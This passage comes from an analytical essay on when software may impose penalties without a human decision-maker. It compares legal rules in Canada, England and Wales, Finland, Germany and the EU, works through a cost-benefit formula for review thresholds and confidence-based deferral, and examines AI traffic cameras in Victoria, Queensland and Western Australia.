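|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | Software may decide alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Software may decide alone |
| III | 51–75% | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person, with human involvement at defined points along the way |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A person, with human involvement at defined points along the way |

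The directive allows full automation at Levels I and II but not at Levels III and IV. It requires more thorough outside review and fuller explanations as the level rises, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board.

Mitigation can move a system across the line. If a department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. A system with a risk score of 58% would start in Level III, where a person has to make the final decision. The deduction lowers its score to about 49%, which puts it in Level II, where software may decide alone. Some mitigation makes harm less likely, so a discount is not unreasonable. But departments also earn points for consulting the right offices and keeping good records, which do not make a wrong decision any less serious for the person who receives it.

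The score also applies to the system rather than to each case. A department that used one system for all its penalties would get a single level, so a €40 penalty and a €4,000 penalty could be on the same side of the line. This is a weakness for someone with an unusually large penalty, but it lets the department consider the system as a whole, including who its clients are, which a cap on each case cannot do.

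### Listed offences: automatic online conviction

The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 allows automatic online conviction for some minor offences in England and Wales. The offence must be one that only magistrates' courts try and that cannot lead to prison, and ministers must have listed it in regulations. While the bill was before Parliament, the government said it intended to start with three offences: failing to produce a ticket on a train, failing to produce one on a tram, and fishing with an unlicensed rod.

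The process would work like this:

1. The prosecutor charges an adult or a company in writing and offers the automatic route.
2. The defendant reads the evidence and the proposed penalty online.
3. The defendant pleads guilty and separately agrees to automatic conviction.
4. Software records the conviction and imposes a fixed fine, together with any costs, surcharge or compensation. No magistrate looks at the case.

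A defendant who disputes the charge, or does not reply, stays in the ordinary system, where a magistrate deals with the case. Someone who never opens the letter therefore cannot be convicted automatically, though a magistrate can still convict them in their absence. With the Finnish charge for uninsured vehicles and the order for payment, by contrast, automation goes ahead because the person is silent.

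The remaining danger is a mistaken guilty plea. Some people may have a defence they do not recognise, or may prefer a quick fine to months of worry. The Act lets a magistrates' court set aside a conviction that appears unjust, or replace an unjust fine, but in practice somebody has to alert the court. The plea also leads to a criminal conviction, which may matter more than the fine.

### Sector: the EU AI Act

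The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by their intended purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. The list also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, which settles disputes outside court through methods such as mediation and arbitration. According to the preamble, these out-of-court uses are covered when the outcome has legal effects for the parties. The Act sets no minimum sum, so a tool that advises on a dispute over a €50 refund can be high-risk.

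"High-risk" systems are allowed, but providers must manage risks, keep records, and design the system so that people can oversee and override it. The oversight requirement does not mean a person must examine every case. The preamble states, however, that while AI may support judges, final decisions must remain "human-driven".

The exceptions cover systems that do not pose a significant risk, and in particular:

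- systems that perform a narrow procedural task
- systems that improve the result of work a person has already finished
- systems that detect departures from earlier decision patterns, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- systems that do preparatory work for an assessment

None of these exceptions applies if the system profiles people. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, are not high-risk. The Act generally does not cover simple software that only carries out rules written by people, because such software does not meet the Act's definition of AI. A conventional program that matches registers and applies a tariff could therefore fall entirely outside the Act, even if it issued a million penalties a year.

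These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Barczentewicz reports that EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and the amendment entered into force in July.

### One €400 penalty, seven answers

The table applies each rule to the uninsured car, or to a comparable penalty where the rule covers different offences or another currency.

| Rule | Can software impose the penalty alone? | What does the owner's objection change? |
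|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Only if a law authorises it and includes safeguards | Depends on the safeguards in that law |
| UK Articles 22A–22D | Yes, if the authority has the power to penalise and uses no sensitive data | The owner can have a person intervene |
| German section 35a | Only for an administrative charge that involves no discretion, and with specific legal permission | The authority must consider evidence of the sale |
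| Finland's 2023 rules | Yes, if nothing needs individual consideration | Evidence that needs weighing goes to an official, and the owner can request a free revision |
| Canada's directive | Yes, if the system is at Level I or II | The owner can use the available appeal routes, but the system's level stays the same |
| Automatic online conviction | Only if ministers have listed the offence and the owner pleads guilty | The case goes to a magistrate |
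| EU AI Act | The rule for courts does not cover it, because the authority is not a court | If the owner appeals, AI that helps the judge assess the case may be high-risk |

Several of these rules can apply at once. A Finnish authority must comply with both the GDPR and Finnish law, and it meets the GDPR's requirements partly because Finnish law provides the authorisation that Article 22 requires.

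The rules differ most in how they treat the owner's objection. In England and Wales, a denial keeps the case out of the automatic procedure before any penalty is imposed, while the UK's data protection rules allow a penalty to be imposed before a person reviews the case. The difference matters most to owners who would miss the deadline for objecting.

Most of the answers in the table would be the same whether the amount was €40 or €4,000. The German and Finnish rules select easy cases, whatever is at stake, while Canada's directive is meant to select systems whose decisions do little harm. An authority that wanted to automate only cases that are both easy and low in harm would have to add a limit of its own.

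### Which lines can people check, and which can institutions bend?

A list of offences is the easiest line to verify. A defendant can compare the charge with the regulations, with almost nothing to interpret. Ministers can lengthen the list, but only in public. The AI Act's category for courts is also easy for an outsider to identify, but its exceptions are not. A tool that summarises the evidence for a judge might be doing preparatory work or shaping the result, and the provider makes the initial assessment of which it is.

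Canada draws its line at a numerical score, and departments have to publish the results of their assessments, so anyone can check the arithmetic. The answers behind the score are harder to check, because the department that wants the system judges for itself how reversible its decisions are. A small change in one answer can matter when the score is close to 50%.

Whether a decision involves discretion is fairly easy to check when a statute fixes both the conditions and the amount. It is less clear when an authority has turned its discretion into internal rules and then says that no judgement remains. Courts can also move the line, as the Dutch Supreme Court did with its 2016 ruling on uninsured vehicles. The ruling did not change the cases themselves, but it left less reason to look at each one individually.

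A line based on a decision's effect on the person is the easiest to reinterpret, because so much depends on how "significantly", "solely" and "meaningful" are read. Reinterpretation can also favour the person, as it did in the SCHUFA case, which extended people's protection. But a refused applicant cannot tell whether the bank relied heavily on a score or merely glanced at it. The bank could show this by publishing how often its staff depart from the score, and an authority could do the same for the penalties its officials approve. Neither the GDPR nor its UK replacement expressly requires them to publish that figure.

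## At what level should the line be set?

An institution that wants a monetary limit can calculate one by comparing the cost of human review with the harm it prevents. The calculation uses five quantities:

- v: the sum at stake in a case
- c: the cost of human review
- e1: the machine's error rate when it decides alone
- e2: the error rate that remains with human review
- k: the harm an error does per dollar at stake

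Without review, the expected harm from a case is e1 × k × v. Review reduces it to e2 × k × v but costs c. Review therefore pays when

(e1 − e2) × k × v > c

The stakes threshold is the sum at which the two sides are equal:

v* = c / ((e1 − e2) × k)

The same considerations appear in *Mathews v. Eldridge*: the private interest (k × v), the accuracy a safeguard would add (e1 − e2), and the safeguard's cost to the government (c).

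Suppose review costs $20 per case and reduces the error rate from 4% to 1%. If each dollar wrongly lost counts as one dollar of harm, k is 1 and the threshold is $20 / 0.03, or about $667. If the institution thinks a wrongful penalty does three times as much harm as the amount lost, because people miss rent or spend days sorting it out, k is 3 and the threshold falls to about $222.

An agency that has picked a round number can run the formula backwards to see what value of k it has assumed. With the same costs and error rates, an agency that automates everything below $2,000 is treating each dollar wrongly taken from someone as 33 cents of harm (k = 0.33).

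### Two ways to reach $2,000

The threshold can rise because the machine improves or because the reviewers get worse. The table shows both, starting from the first example, with k at 1. The last two columns give the expected cost of a $1,500 case, including the $20 for review where it applies.

| Situation | e1 | e2 | Threshold | Cost with review | Cost without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4% | 1% | $667 | $35 | $60 |
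| Better machine | 2% | 1% | $2,000 | $35 | $30 |
| Careless reviewers | 4% | 3% | $2,000 | $65 | $60 |

Under the formula, the $1,500 case, which previously went to a person, should be automated in both new situations. The total cost falls from $35 to $30 with the better machine, but rises to $60 with careless reviewers. Careless review isn't worth $20, as the formula implies, but making the reviewers careful again would save $30 a case.

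Even the better machine doubles the expected loss to the person in the case, from $15 to $30, while saving the institution $20 on review. The formula adds these amounts together as if they fell to the same party.

An institution can't tell the two situations apart from the threshold or from the share of outcomes that reviewers change. If reviewers only correct errors and never introduce them, that share falls from 3% to 1% in both situations. The institution has to measure e1 and e2 separately. It can estimate e1 by auditing a random sample of the machine's decisions or proposals before review, and e2 by auditing a random sample of cases after review. The auditors need more time than ordinary reviewers and should not see the earlier outcome. Appeals are a poor substitute for these audits because most people never appeal.

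An agency can test its reviewers directly by planting errors. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as either a person's or an AI's, and measured how far the experts corrected it. An agency could do something similar with invented cases, keeping the errors equally hard to catch from year to year. If reviewers caught fewer of them, the agency would know that its reviewers had changed, and not just its machine.

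A better machine may make reviewers careless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. If the machine's error rate fell to 2% and reviewers became so careless that 1.9% of cases were still wrong after review, the threshold under the formula would be $20,000.

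### Court review in Los Angeles

Debt cases in Los Angeles illustrate these quantities. When a defendant doesn't respond to a claim, the creditor can ask for a default judgment. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. The court's staff review as many as 30,000 of these requests a year, spending about four minutes on each to check more than a dozen legal requirements.

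*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to companies that buy old debts. In 4%, the court should have refused judgment altogether, for example because the claim was too old. In 10%, the sum was too high, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected before judgment. The value of e2 therefore depends heavily on what counts as an error.

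The researchers drew 92 of these cases from all requests, granted or refused. Six of them had defects serious enough for refusal, but the court refused none of the 92 on the grounds the researchers checked. Granting every request unread would have had the same result, so e1 − e2 was zero for these defects, and no sum would have been large enough to justify the four minutes.

Human review can still be useful. The researchers also trained 66 law students and gave them a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. Students without an AI assistant rejected 73% of the requests with the most serious defects, and students with one rejected 82%, though there were only 11 such requests among the 204 reviews in each group. A court that found e1 − e2 close to zero would have reason to try longer reviews and a checklist before giving up on human review.

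Students without the assistant also wrongly rejected 18% of the requests that had no such defect. If wrongful grants and wrongful refusals count equally, granting everything would have been right about 95% of the time, compared with 81% for unaided students and 90% for those with the assistant. On that measure, review did more harm than good. But the measure ignores that a company whose valid request is refused knows about the refusal and can respond, while a defendant who has never seen the papers may first learn of a wrongful judgment when money is taken from their wages.

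The assistant made students about 26% faster on the average requirement. Cheaper review lowers the threshold. If the cost of review in the first example fell by 26%, to $14.80, the threshold would fall from $667 to $493. Better software can therefore be a reason to review more small cases.

Worledge and colleagues also compared students using the assistant with the assistant alone, the comparison used in the formula. Adding a student raised accuracy by one to three percentage points on six requirements and lowered it by two points on the seventh. The overall advantage was not statistically significant. If a review costs $20 and k is 1, a three-point gain gives a threshold of $667, a one-point gain gives $2,000, and with no gain there is no threshold. An institution with estimates this uncertain should publish a range and explain why it chose a particular point within it.

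### Adding the machine's confidence

An average error rate treats all cases of the same value alike, but a camera may read one number plate perfectly and barely make out the next in heavy rain. It would make sense to send only the second to a person.

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives the best rule for a pattern recognition system that can decline to classify an input, an ability now called the reject option. In the rule's cost-based form, the system declines when the chance of an error is greater than the cost of declining divided by the cost of an error. If referring a case to a person costs $20 and an error costs $200, the system should refer any case with more than a 10% chance of error.

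Researchers now usually call this selective prediction, and describe it with two measurements. Coverage is the share of cases the machine decides, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Research on deferral to humans adds that the person who takes over can also be wrong. In the formula, this means replacing the average e1 with r, the chance that the machine is wrong in this particular case. A person should then review the case when

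r > e2 + c / (k × v)

The table applies this rule with a review cost of $20 and an e2 of 1%. It uses a k of 1 when the machine proposes to clear someone and 3 when it proposes a penalty. For simplicity, it assumes that reviewers' errors are as harmful as the machine's.

| Sum at stake | Review a proposed clearance if r exceeds | Review a proposed penalty if r exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 41% | 14.3% |
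| $200 | 11% | 4.3% |
| $1,000 | 3% | 1.7% |
| $5,000 | 1.4% | 1.1% |

A flat $667 threshold would let the machine impose a $200 penalty that had a 30% chance of being wrong, but would require a person to decide on a $1,000 penalty that was almost certainly right. The combined rule would have a person decide on the $200 penalty and let the machine impose the $1,000 one.

In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested a rule of this kind on software that predicted whether the Columbia River would be warm enough on a given day to stress salmon. They treated a missed warm day as 100 times as bad as a review, and a false alarm as three times as bad. If reviewers are perfect, the software should therefore send them a "safe" prediction when it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, but a "warm" prediction only when that chance is above 33%.

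The reviewers in this test could also lower overall accuracy, for example if they are right 90% of the time and the machine is right in 93% of the cases it passes on to them. Their effect depends on how accurate they are on the difficult cases they receive, which may be well below their average accuracy. An e2 measured on ordinary cases could therefore make review look more useful than it is.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy in their experiments was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones. Showing those people the AI's prediction improved the results very little. Both findings support spending reviewers' time on fewer cases.

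The combined rule never requires review once r falls below e2, even if the case is worth a million dollars, and few institutions would accept that. It would be reasonable if r were exactly right, but r is an estimate. An institution could also keep a fixed cap and use the machine's confidence only to pick out doubtful cases below it.

### Does confidence track error?

The rule works only if the machine's confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 5 in every 100 decisions with a stated 5% chance of error turn out to be wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities are inaccurate. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a 2021 survey, warns against using the rule with confidence scores estimated from data. The rule can still do well in practice. Yu and colleagues found that,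 on the Columbia River, Chow's rule incurred a loss of 0.416 review units a day, compared with 0.567 for a more elaborate method that was slightly better at ranking cases by risk.

Simple software that applies a tariff usually has no confidence score. Language models, which can read a driver's letter or a tenant's complaint, will produce one if prompted. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, 200 multiple-choice questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. A model that guessed among four options and stated 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875.

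The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer at 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, mostly because it was far too confident on two types of question. It was also one of Google's newest models at the time, so an agency can't assume that an upgrade will preserve or improve calibration.

A model's confidence can be informative even when the stated number is wrong. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o's confidence, after statistical correction, predicted its errors and the questions on which it abstained. Developers can also build the threshold into the model's instructions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating a confidence target with each question. With a target of 90%, a right answer scores one point, a wrong answer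 loses nine and "I don't know" scores zero, so answering has a positive expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports training a single model to answer or abstain according to whatever target the user sets.

An institution can avoid relying on the stated number by setting the line from cases with known answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes one way to do this:

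1. Take a sample of cases and establish the right answer to each.
2. For each possible confidence line, calculate the machine's error rate on the cases it would decide.
3. Add a margin to allow for the size of the sample.
4. Choose the line that lets the machine decide the most cases while the error rate, including the margin, stays within the target.

The error target has to apply to the cases the machine decides. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes the chance of releasing a wrong answer from the error rate among released answers. If a machine receives 1,000 cases, decides 200 and gets 10 of those wrong, its error rate is 1% across all cases but 5% among the cases it decided. Someone who receives an automatic penalty needs to know the 5% figure, even though an agency could truthfully publish the 1% figure.

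The line is also valid only for cases like those in the sample. When Yu and colleagues tried their system at ten other river stations, a built-in check flagged every case as too unfamiliar and sent it to review. That is safe if there are enough reviewers, but an agency that has just automated a type of case may no longer have them.

A single threshold can also affect groups differently. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) cites research in which one confidence threshold accepted requests in English more often than in other languages. In the paper's own tests on African languages, recalibrating the models separately for each language made their stated confidence more accurate, but did not increase the share of questions they could answer at their English error rate. An agency with such models would have to send more of some groups' cases to people, who may be slower, or accept more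 errors for those groups.

### Choosing k

An agency can count late fees, lost working days and requests for hardship refunds to inform k, but it still has to decide how much a missed meal matters compared with 20 dollars of an official's time. This is a moral judgement, so the people who make it should be publicly accountable, and k should be open to challenge.

k also varies from person to person. For someone with no savings it might be 10, which would lower the threshold in the first example to about $67. A single average would be too high for most people and much too low for a few, and this is a reason to combine the threshold with the protected balances and exclusions described earlier.

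Wrongful clearances can be serious too. Letting a speeding driver off costs the state a fine and may leave a dangerous driver on the road. In a dispute between two parties, using different values of k would favour one side. That might be justified when one party is a debt buyer and the other an individual who has not answered, but the institution should say so openly.

The formula also leaves out correlated errors, so an institution would still need a cap on the number of cases.

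### Do people value a human decision in itself?

Some people may want a person to hear their case even if the outcome would be the same. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested how Americans judge the fairness of human and AI judges. In the first experiment, 1,710 people each read one story in which a court refused a man a refund for a $2,500 camera, denied him bail, or gave him the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning.

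Participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair on a seven-point scale. The gap was 0.35 points for the camera, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the sentence, but the differences between these three gaps were small enough to be due to chance. The experiment gives little support to the idea that people mind a machine less when only money is at stake. It does not rule this out for very small sums, because the camera case involved $2,500, which is a lot to lose.

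A second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, found that a human judge was rated 0.58 points fairer than an algorithm. A hearing raised the fairness rating by 0.29 points and understandable reasoning raised it by 0.30, whether the judge was human or not. An algorithm that offered both would therefore seem about as fair as a human who offered neither, and in small cases humans often decide without a hearing.

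The researchers also estimated why people preferred human judges. Beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness accounted for about 57% of the gap, while the feeling that John had been able to voice his arguments accounted for only 2%. These estimates depend on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. If the estimates are roughly right, much of the preference for a human is a preference for fewer errors, which e1 − e2 already includes.

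People who face a penalty themselves may also judge it differently from people who only read about one. In *Judged by Robots*, Locci and Massoni (2025) ran a game in which players could be punished for breaking a rule on contributing to a common fund. Players considered human and algorithmic punishments similarly fair, except that they thought better of humans who chose a lighter penalty. Rule-breakers preferred the algorithm when their violation was serious and the size of the penalty was uncertain.

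If a human decision is worth h dollars to the person whatever the outcome, the institution can subtract h from the cost of review:

v* = (c − h) / ((e1 − e2) × k)

With h at $5, the threshold in the first example falls from $667 to $500. But ratings of fairness are a risky way to estimate h. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) report two experiments with 7,651 people. Having a human judge consult an algorithm's recommendation but make the final decision removed the fairness gap overall, even when the judge barely examined the case, although it only partly closed the gap among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed process look legitimate. An institution that set h from such ratings could pay for nominal review that reassures people but corrects almost no errors.

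## What does traffic enforcement show?

The Australian states of Victoria and Queensland use roadside cameras to detect drivers using phones and people wearing seatbelts wrongly or not at all. Image-recognition software flags possible offences, and people decide which lead to a fine. Auditors in both states have published how many cases reach each stage, so these programmes offer some of the best evidence on how often reviewers overrule a machine.

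### From photograph to fine

Victoria began with a three-month trial, during which offenders received advisory letters, and started issuing fines on 1 July 2023. A contractor, Jenoptik Australia, operates the cameras from mobile trailers. VAGO's *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026), a report by the Victorian Auditor-General's Office, describes what happens to each photograph:

1. The software scans it. If it finds no offence, it deletes the photograph, and no person sees it.
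2. If it finds a possible offence, a Jenoptik employee makes a first check.
3. A team leader checks that the camera session was valid, for example that the camera was in the right place.
4. Two employees examine the photograph independently. If they disagree, a team leader decides, and if they are unsure, the photograph goes to the police.
5. Victoria Police makes the final decision and issues any fine.
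6. The driver can contest the fine in court.

Queensland has fewer steps. According to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025), staff at an outside vendor check each photograph the software flags. Two people at the Queensland Revenue Office then review every case the vendor refers.

| Stage | Victoria, July 2023 to September 2025 | Queensland, 2024 |
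|---|---|---|
| Software examines | 1,000 vehicles | 208.4 million assessments |
| Contractor's staff review | 147 | 2.7 million |
| Police or revenue office reviews | 7 | 137,000 |
| Fines | 6 | 114,000 |

The Victorian column gives a rate per 1,000 vehicles. Victoria's cameras photographed 31.4 million vehicles, and the police issued 188,493 fines. Queensland counts assessments rather than vehicles, and its software can assess one photograph for both a phone and a seatbelt, so the two columns are not directly comparable. Queensland's fines also include some that it later withdrew.

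In both states, the contractor's staff rejected about 95% of the cases the software flagged. Officials then rejected about one in seven of the remaining cases in Victoria and one in six in Queensland, so about 4% of flags ended in a fine.

This is very different from the near-automatic approvals at Revenue NSW and the Los Angeles court. The camera reviewers have the advantage of seeing the evidence itself and answering a narrow question about it. It also helps that most of what they see is not a punishable offence, so rejecting a case is routine. If the software improved until nearly every flag was right, rejections would become rare and reviewers might become less careful.

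### Software clears drivers, but people penalise them

Both programmes fully automate most of their decisions. Software alone cleared about 85.3% of vehicles in Victoria, or nearly 27 million in total, and 98.7% of assessments in Queensland. But neither state lets software issue a fine on its own.

This division of work saves a lot of time. If one look at a photograph takes 20 seconds, looking once at every vehicle in Victoria would have taken about 175,000 hours, compared with about 26,000 hours for only the flagged vehicles.

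It also reflects who is harmed by a mistake. A wrongful fine leaves a particular driver with a bill for several hundred dollars and demerit points, which can add up to the loss of a licence. A wrongful clearance lets an offender drive on, which can endanger others. But a single missed photograph probably adds little danger, because the driver may well pass another camera and deterrence depends on the overall chance of getting caught. It is therefore reasonable to accept a higher risk of error when clearing someone than when penalising them.

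However, wrongful clearances come to light only if someone rechecks photographs the software has rejected, and Victoria's privacy rules normally require those photographs to be deleted within 24 hours. The rules allow the transport camera programme to keep photographs it needs for monitoring for up to six months. VAGO found that the Department of Justice and Community Safety, which runs the programme, had kept some for longer while assessing the software's accuracy. The department's procedures allowed it to keep photographs indefinitely to improve the software. Jenoptik's backups held images for seven years until the audit led the company to change them.

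Deletion protects millions of people who have done nothing wrong, but it destroys the evidence of what the software missed. Six months is long enough to re-examine a random sample, but too short to build a permanent set of photographs for comparing each new version of the software with the last.

Queensland's transport department compares the software's results with human assessments every week. In the Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025), an audit official said that the results also help train the software.

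### Why a 4% confirmation rate does not mean 96% error

If Victoria had turned every flag into a fine, it would have issued about 4.6 million fines instead of 188,493. But an agency that wanted to remove its reviewers would use a different filter. When people check every flag, it makes sense to flag anything remotely suspicious, because a false alarm takes only a few seconds to dismiss, while no one reviews what the software misses. The Queensland Audit Office says the large number of reviews lets people check more of the software's assessments while its accuracy improves.

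Suppose 650 of 100,000 drivers are committing an offence. The software scores each photograph, and the agency chooses the threshold for flagging a case.

| Setting | Flags | Offenders caught | Innocent drivers flagged | Share of flags that are wrong | Offenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 14,700 | 640 | 14,060 | 96% | 10 |
| Strict | 410 | 400 | 10 | 2% | 250 |

The same software produces both rows. An agency that fined people automatically would presumably choose something like the strict setting, and would have to accept missing 250 offenders.

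These numbers are invented, and the published totals do not show how the real systems would perform on a strict setting. The agencies may already have much of the evidence needed to find out. If their software records a score for each flag, they could group past flags by score and check how often reviewers confirmed the highest ones, without issuing any automatic fines.

The rejection rate combines the software's false alarms with offences that the photograph could not prove and cases that failed for other reasons, such as an invalid camera session. Jenoptik's staff can reject a photograph when they are unsure what it shows, for example whether a driver is holding a phone or a wallet. Some of those drivers may have been using a phone.

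When offences are rare, full automation is harder than the software's accuracy might suggest. Suppose the software catches all 650 offenders and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. That 1% is 994 people, so about 60% of its flags are wrong. If the cameras then persuade three quarters of the offenders to obey the law, there are far fewer real offences to flag but almost as many false alarms as before. About 86% of flags are now wrong, even though the software works as well as it did. The share of wrong flags measured in a programme's first year may therefore understate the share in later years.

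### What the auditors found

Victoria's auditor, VAGO, concluded that Jenoptik's process for checking photographs identified offences effectively and that the police's approach reduced the risk of incorrect fines. Jenoptik and the police meet to discuss doubtful photographs, and Jenoptik uses the police's decisions to improve its procedures. The police also pay the costs if a driver contests a fine in court, which gives them a reason to be accurate. These findings concern the quality of the process but do not include a measured error rate for fines.

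The auditors had more doubts about the information the department uses to supervise its contractor, Jenoptik. The department assesses Jenoptik on 21 performance indicators. It checks some by sampling data itself, but for others it relies on Jenoptik's own figures without verifying them. Even if those figures are honest, Jenoptik has an interest in what they show.

The department also lost track of which software version was in use. In March 2024 it approved a change, which Jenoptik tried on two cameras, but the department had no records of what happened after May. It could not be certain of the version until it approved a new one in December 2025. Without knowing the version, an agency cannot link a change in errors to a change in the software, or tell whether an old accuracy test still applies.

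VAGO's broadest criticism was that nobody knows whether the cameras make roads safer. The department did not collect data beforehand on crashes, injuries and deaths linked to phones and seatbelts, and the available crash data often do not identify these causes. The department commissioned an evaluation in February 2025, two years after the programme began, and the part on crashes is due in May 2027. It only partly accepted the recommendation to improve how it measures safety.

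The evidence so far is mixed. Annual road deaths in Victoria rose from 266 in 2022–23 to 295 in 2024–25, but there are many other possible causes. The published share of road users breaking the phone and seatbelt laws fell from 0.69% in July to September 2023 to 0.47% two years later. The original business case projected that it would halve roughly every year, to about 0.17% by then. In surveys in both 2022 and 2024, 52% of drivers admitted using a phone. The first part of the evaluation found that the cameras were good at catching large numbers of offenders, but changed an individual's behaviour less than a fine from a police officer or a court appearance did.

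Camera placement also matters because it determines who risks a fine. Most sites were supposed to have a history of relevant crashes, but in a sample of 33, auditors found 15 with no crash records attached. A reviewer who sees only the photograph cannot tell whether there was a good reason to put the camera there.

The Queensland Audit Office's main criticism was that the transport department had not done a full ethical risk assessment of the cameras, a year after the state began requiring structured ethical assessments for AI systems in September 2024. The department also had no central list of its AI systems. But its privacy assessment had covered some questions of discrimination and accountability. The audit office also found clear responsibilities, regular meetings of an oversight board, and several controls on accuracy.

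Such an assessment might have revealed a problem that James Lister, the chair of the parliamentary committee, described to the auditors. Constituents with a medical reason for not wearing a seatbelt had long kept a doctor's letter in the car. One said that police officers had accepted the letter for 38 years. After the cameras arrived, these drivers received fines and learned that they needed a new form. This is one politician's account, and the Queensland Parliament's transcript gives no figures on how many people were affected. Still, an officer at the roadside can consider the letter before issuing a fine, while a camera reviewer never sees it.

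### Western Australia's first year

Western Australia introduced similar cameras more recently and met much stronger public opposition. As in the other states, software deletes photographs that show no suspected offence. At least two people independently review the rest before a fine goes out, according to the WA Government's *Safety cameras*.

Western Australia sent caution notices instead of fines for eight months, using six camera trailers and fixed cameras on a Perth freeway, according to the WA Government's *Live now*. A caution period gives drivers time to adapt and lets an agency test its process before mistakes cost anyone money. It is less useful for predicting how many people will contest fines, because someone who receives a mistaken caution has little reason to object.

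Fines and demerit points began on 8 October 2025. 4X4 Australia's *Heavy handed AI seatbelt fines overturned in WA amid wave of appeals* puts the starting penalties at A$550 for a seatbelt offence and A$500 for using a phone. Drivers are responsible for their passengers' seatbelts, and the Albany Advertiser's *Drivers lose licences after AI road safety cameras detect passengers, children committing traffic offences* reported that some lost their licences over offences by passengers, including children.

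In the first six months, the state issued more than 53,000 seatbelt fines worth over A$29 million. *AI-camera traffic fines withdrawn after drivers appeal* (Bunch) reports that drivers asked for a review of 3,381 of them and the transport department withdrew about 2,050. Drivers therefore contested about 6% of the fines, and the department withdrew about 61% of those contested, or just under 4% of all the seatbelt fines.

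Reece Whitby, the minister responsible for police and road safety, cited the last figure as evidence that the vast majority of fines were accurate. Critics could equally point out that most people who objected won. Neither figure measures how often the cameras and reviewers misread a photograph. Some drivers with a good case may not have objected, and the department withdrew some fines for reasons unrelated to the photograph.

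One such reason was repeated fines. Some drivers received several fines for the same offence on the same day. Others committed further offences before the first letter arrived, so they had no chance to change their behaviour. The state government said it could waive the later fines in such cases, but drivers still had to go through a review, which could take up to 20 business days because of the workload.

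The state also began a review of its penalties, but Road Safety Commissioner Adrian Warner said "we're not doing a review of the AI cameras", as quoted by Page in *WA AI cameras*. The review would consider, among other things, a period of probation instead of a fine or points for a first offence. Shortly before Easter 2026, Warner thought simple changes might come towards the end of the year, but he expected most changes in 2027 or later.

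The programme kept growing in the meantime. In November 2026, Cedar News' *AI traffic cameras fine 300,000 WA drivers in first year* (2026) reported that the state government believed the cameras were making roads safer. The 300,000 fines probably include speeding fines, since the same cameras detect speeding. In 6PR's *‘Robodebt on wheels’* (2026), the campaigner Ross Taylor put the number of seatbelt fines alone at roughly 85,000. New cameras on another Perth freeway were due to start issuing phone and seatbelt fines on 1 December, after their own six-month caution period.

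If Taylor's figure is right, seatbelt fines fell from nearly 9,000 a month in the first six months to around 4,000 afterwards. Drivers may have started wearing their seatbelts properly, as Whitby says they have. But the estimate is rough, and changes in where the cameras operated could also have affected the number of fines.

### A mistaken photograph or a harsh penalty?

Taylor complains mainly about the cameras catching things that did happen, such as passengers reaching down to pick something up or briefly letting the shoulder strap slip while still buckled in. Taylor says police officers used to educate such people. Figures from New South Wales suggest that this kind of offence is common. Xinhua's *Seatbelt fines issued in Australian state surge by over 2,000 pct* (2026) reports that 88% of the state's 126,728 seatbelt fines from cameras in 2024–25 were for wearing a belt incorrectly,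 and only 12% were for not wearing one at all.

Wearing a seatbelt incorrectly can be dangerous, so these fines are not necessarily trivial or unjust. But a better camera or a more careful reviewer would not settle the disagreement over them. Complaints about camera fines involve several problems that need different remedies.

| Problem | Example | Would a closer look at the photograph help? | Possible remedy |
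|---|---|---|---|
| The photograph does not show an offence | A wallet looks like a phone | Yes | More careful review, or a stricter filter |
| The driver has a legal exemption | A medical reason for not wearing a belt | No | Check a register of exemptions before issuing a fine |
| Someone else committed the offence | An adult passenger wears the belt wrongly | No | Let the driver name the passenger |
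| The penalty seems excessive | Several fines arrive before the first warning | No | Start with a caution, or limit repeat fines |

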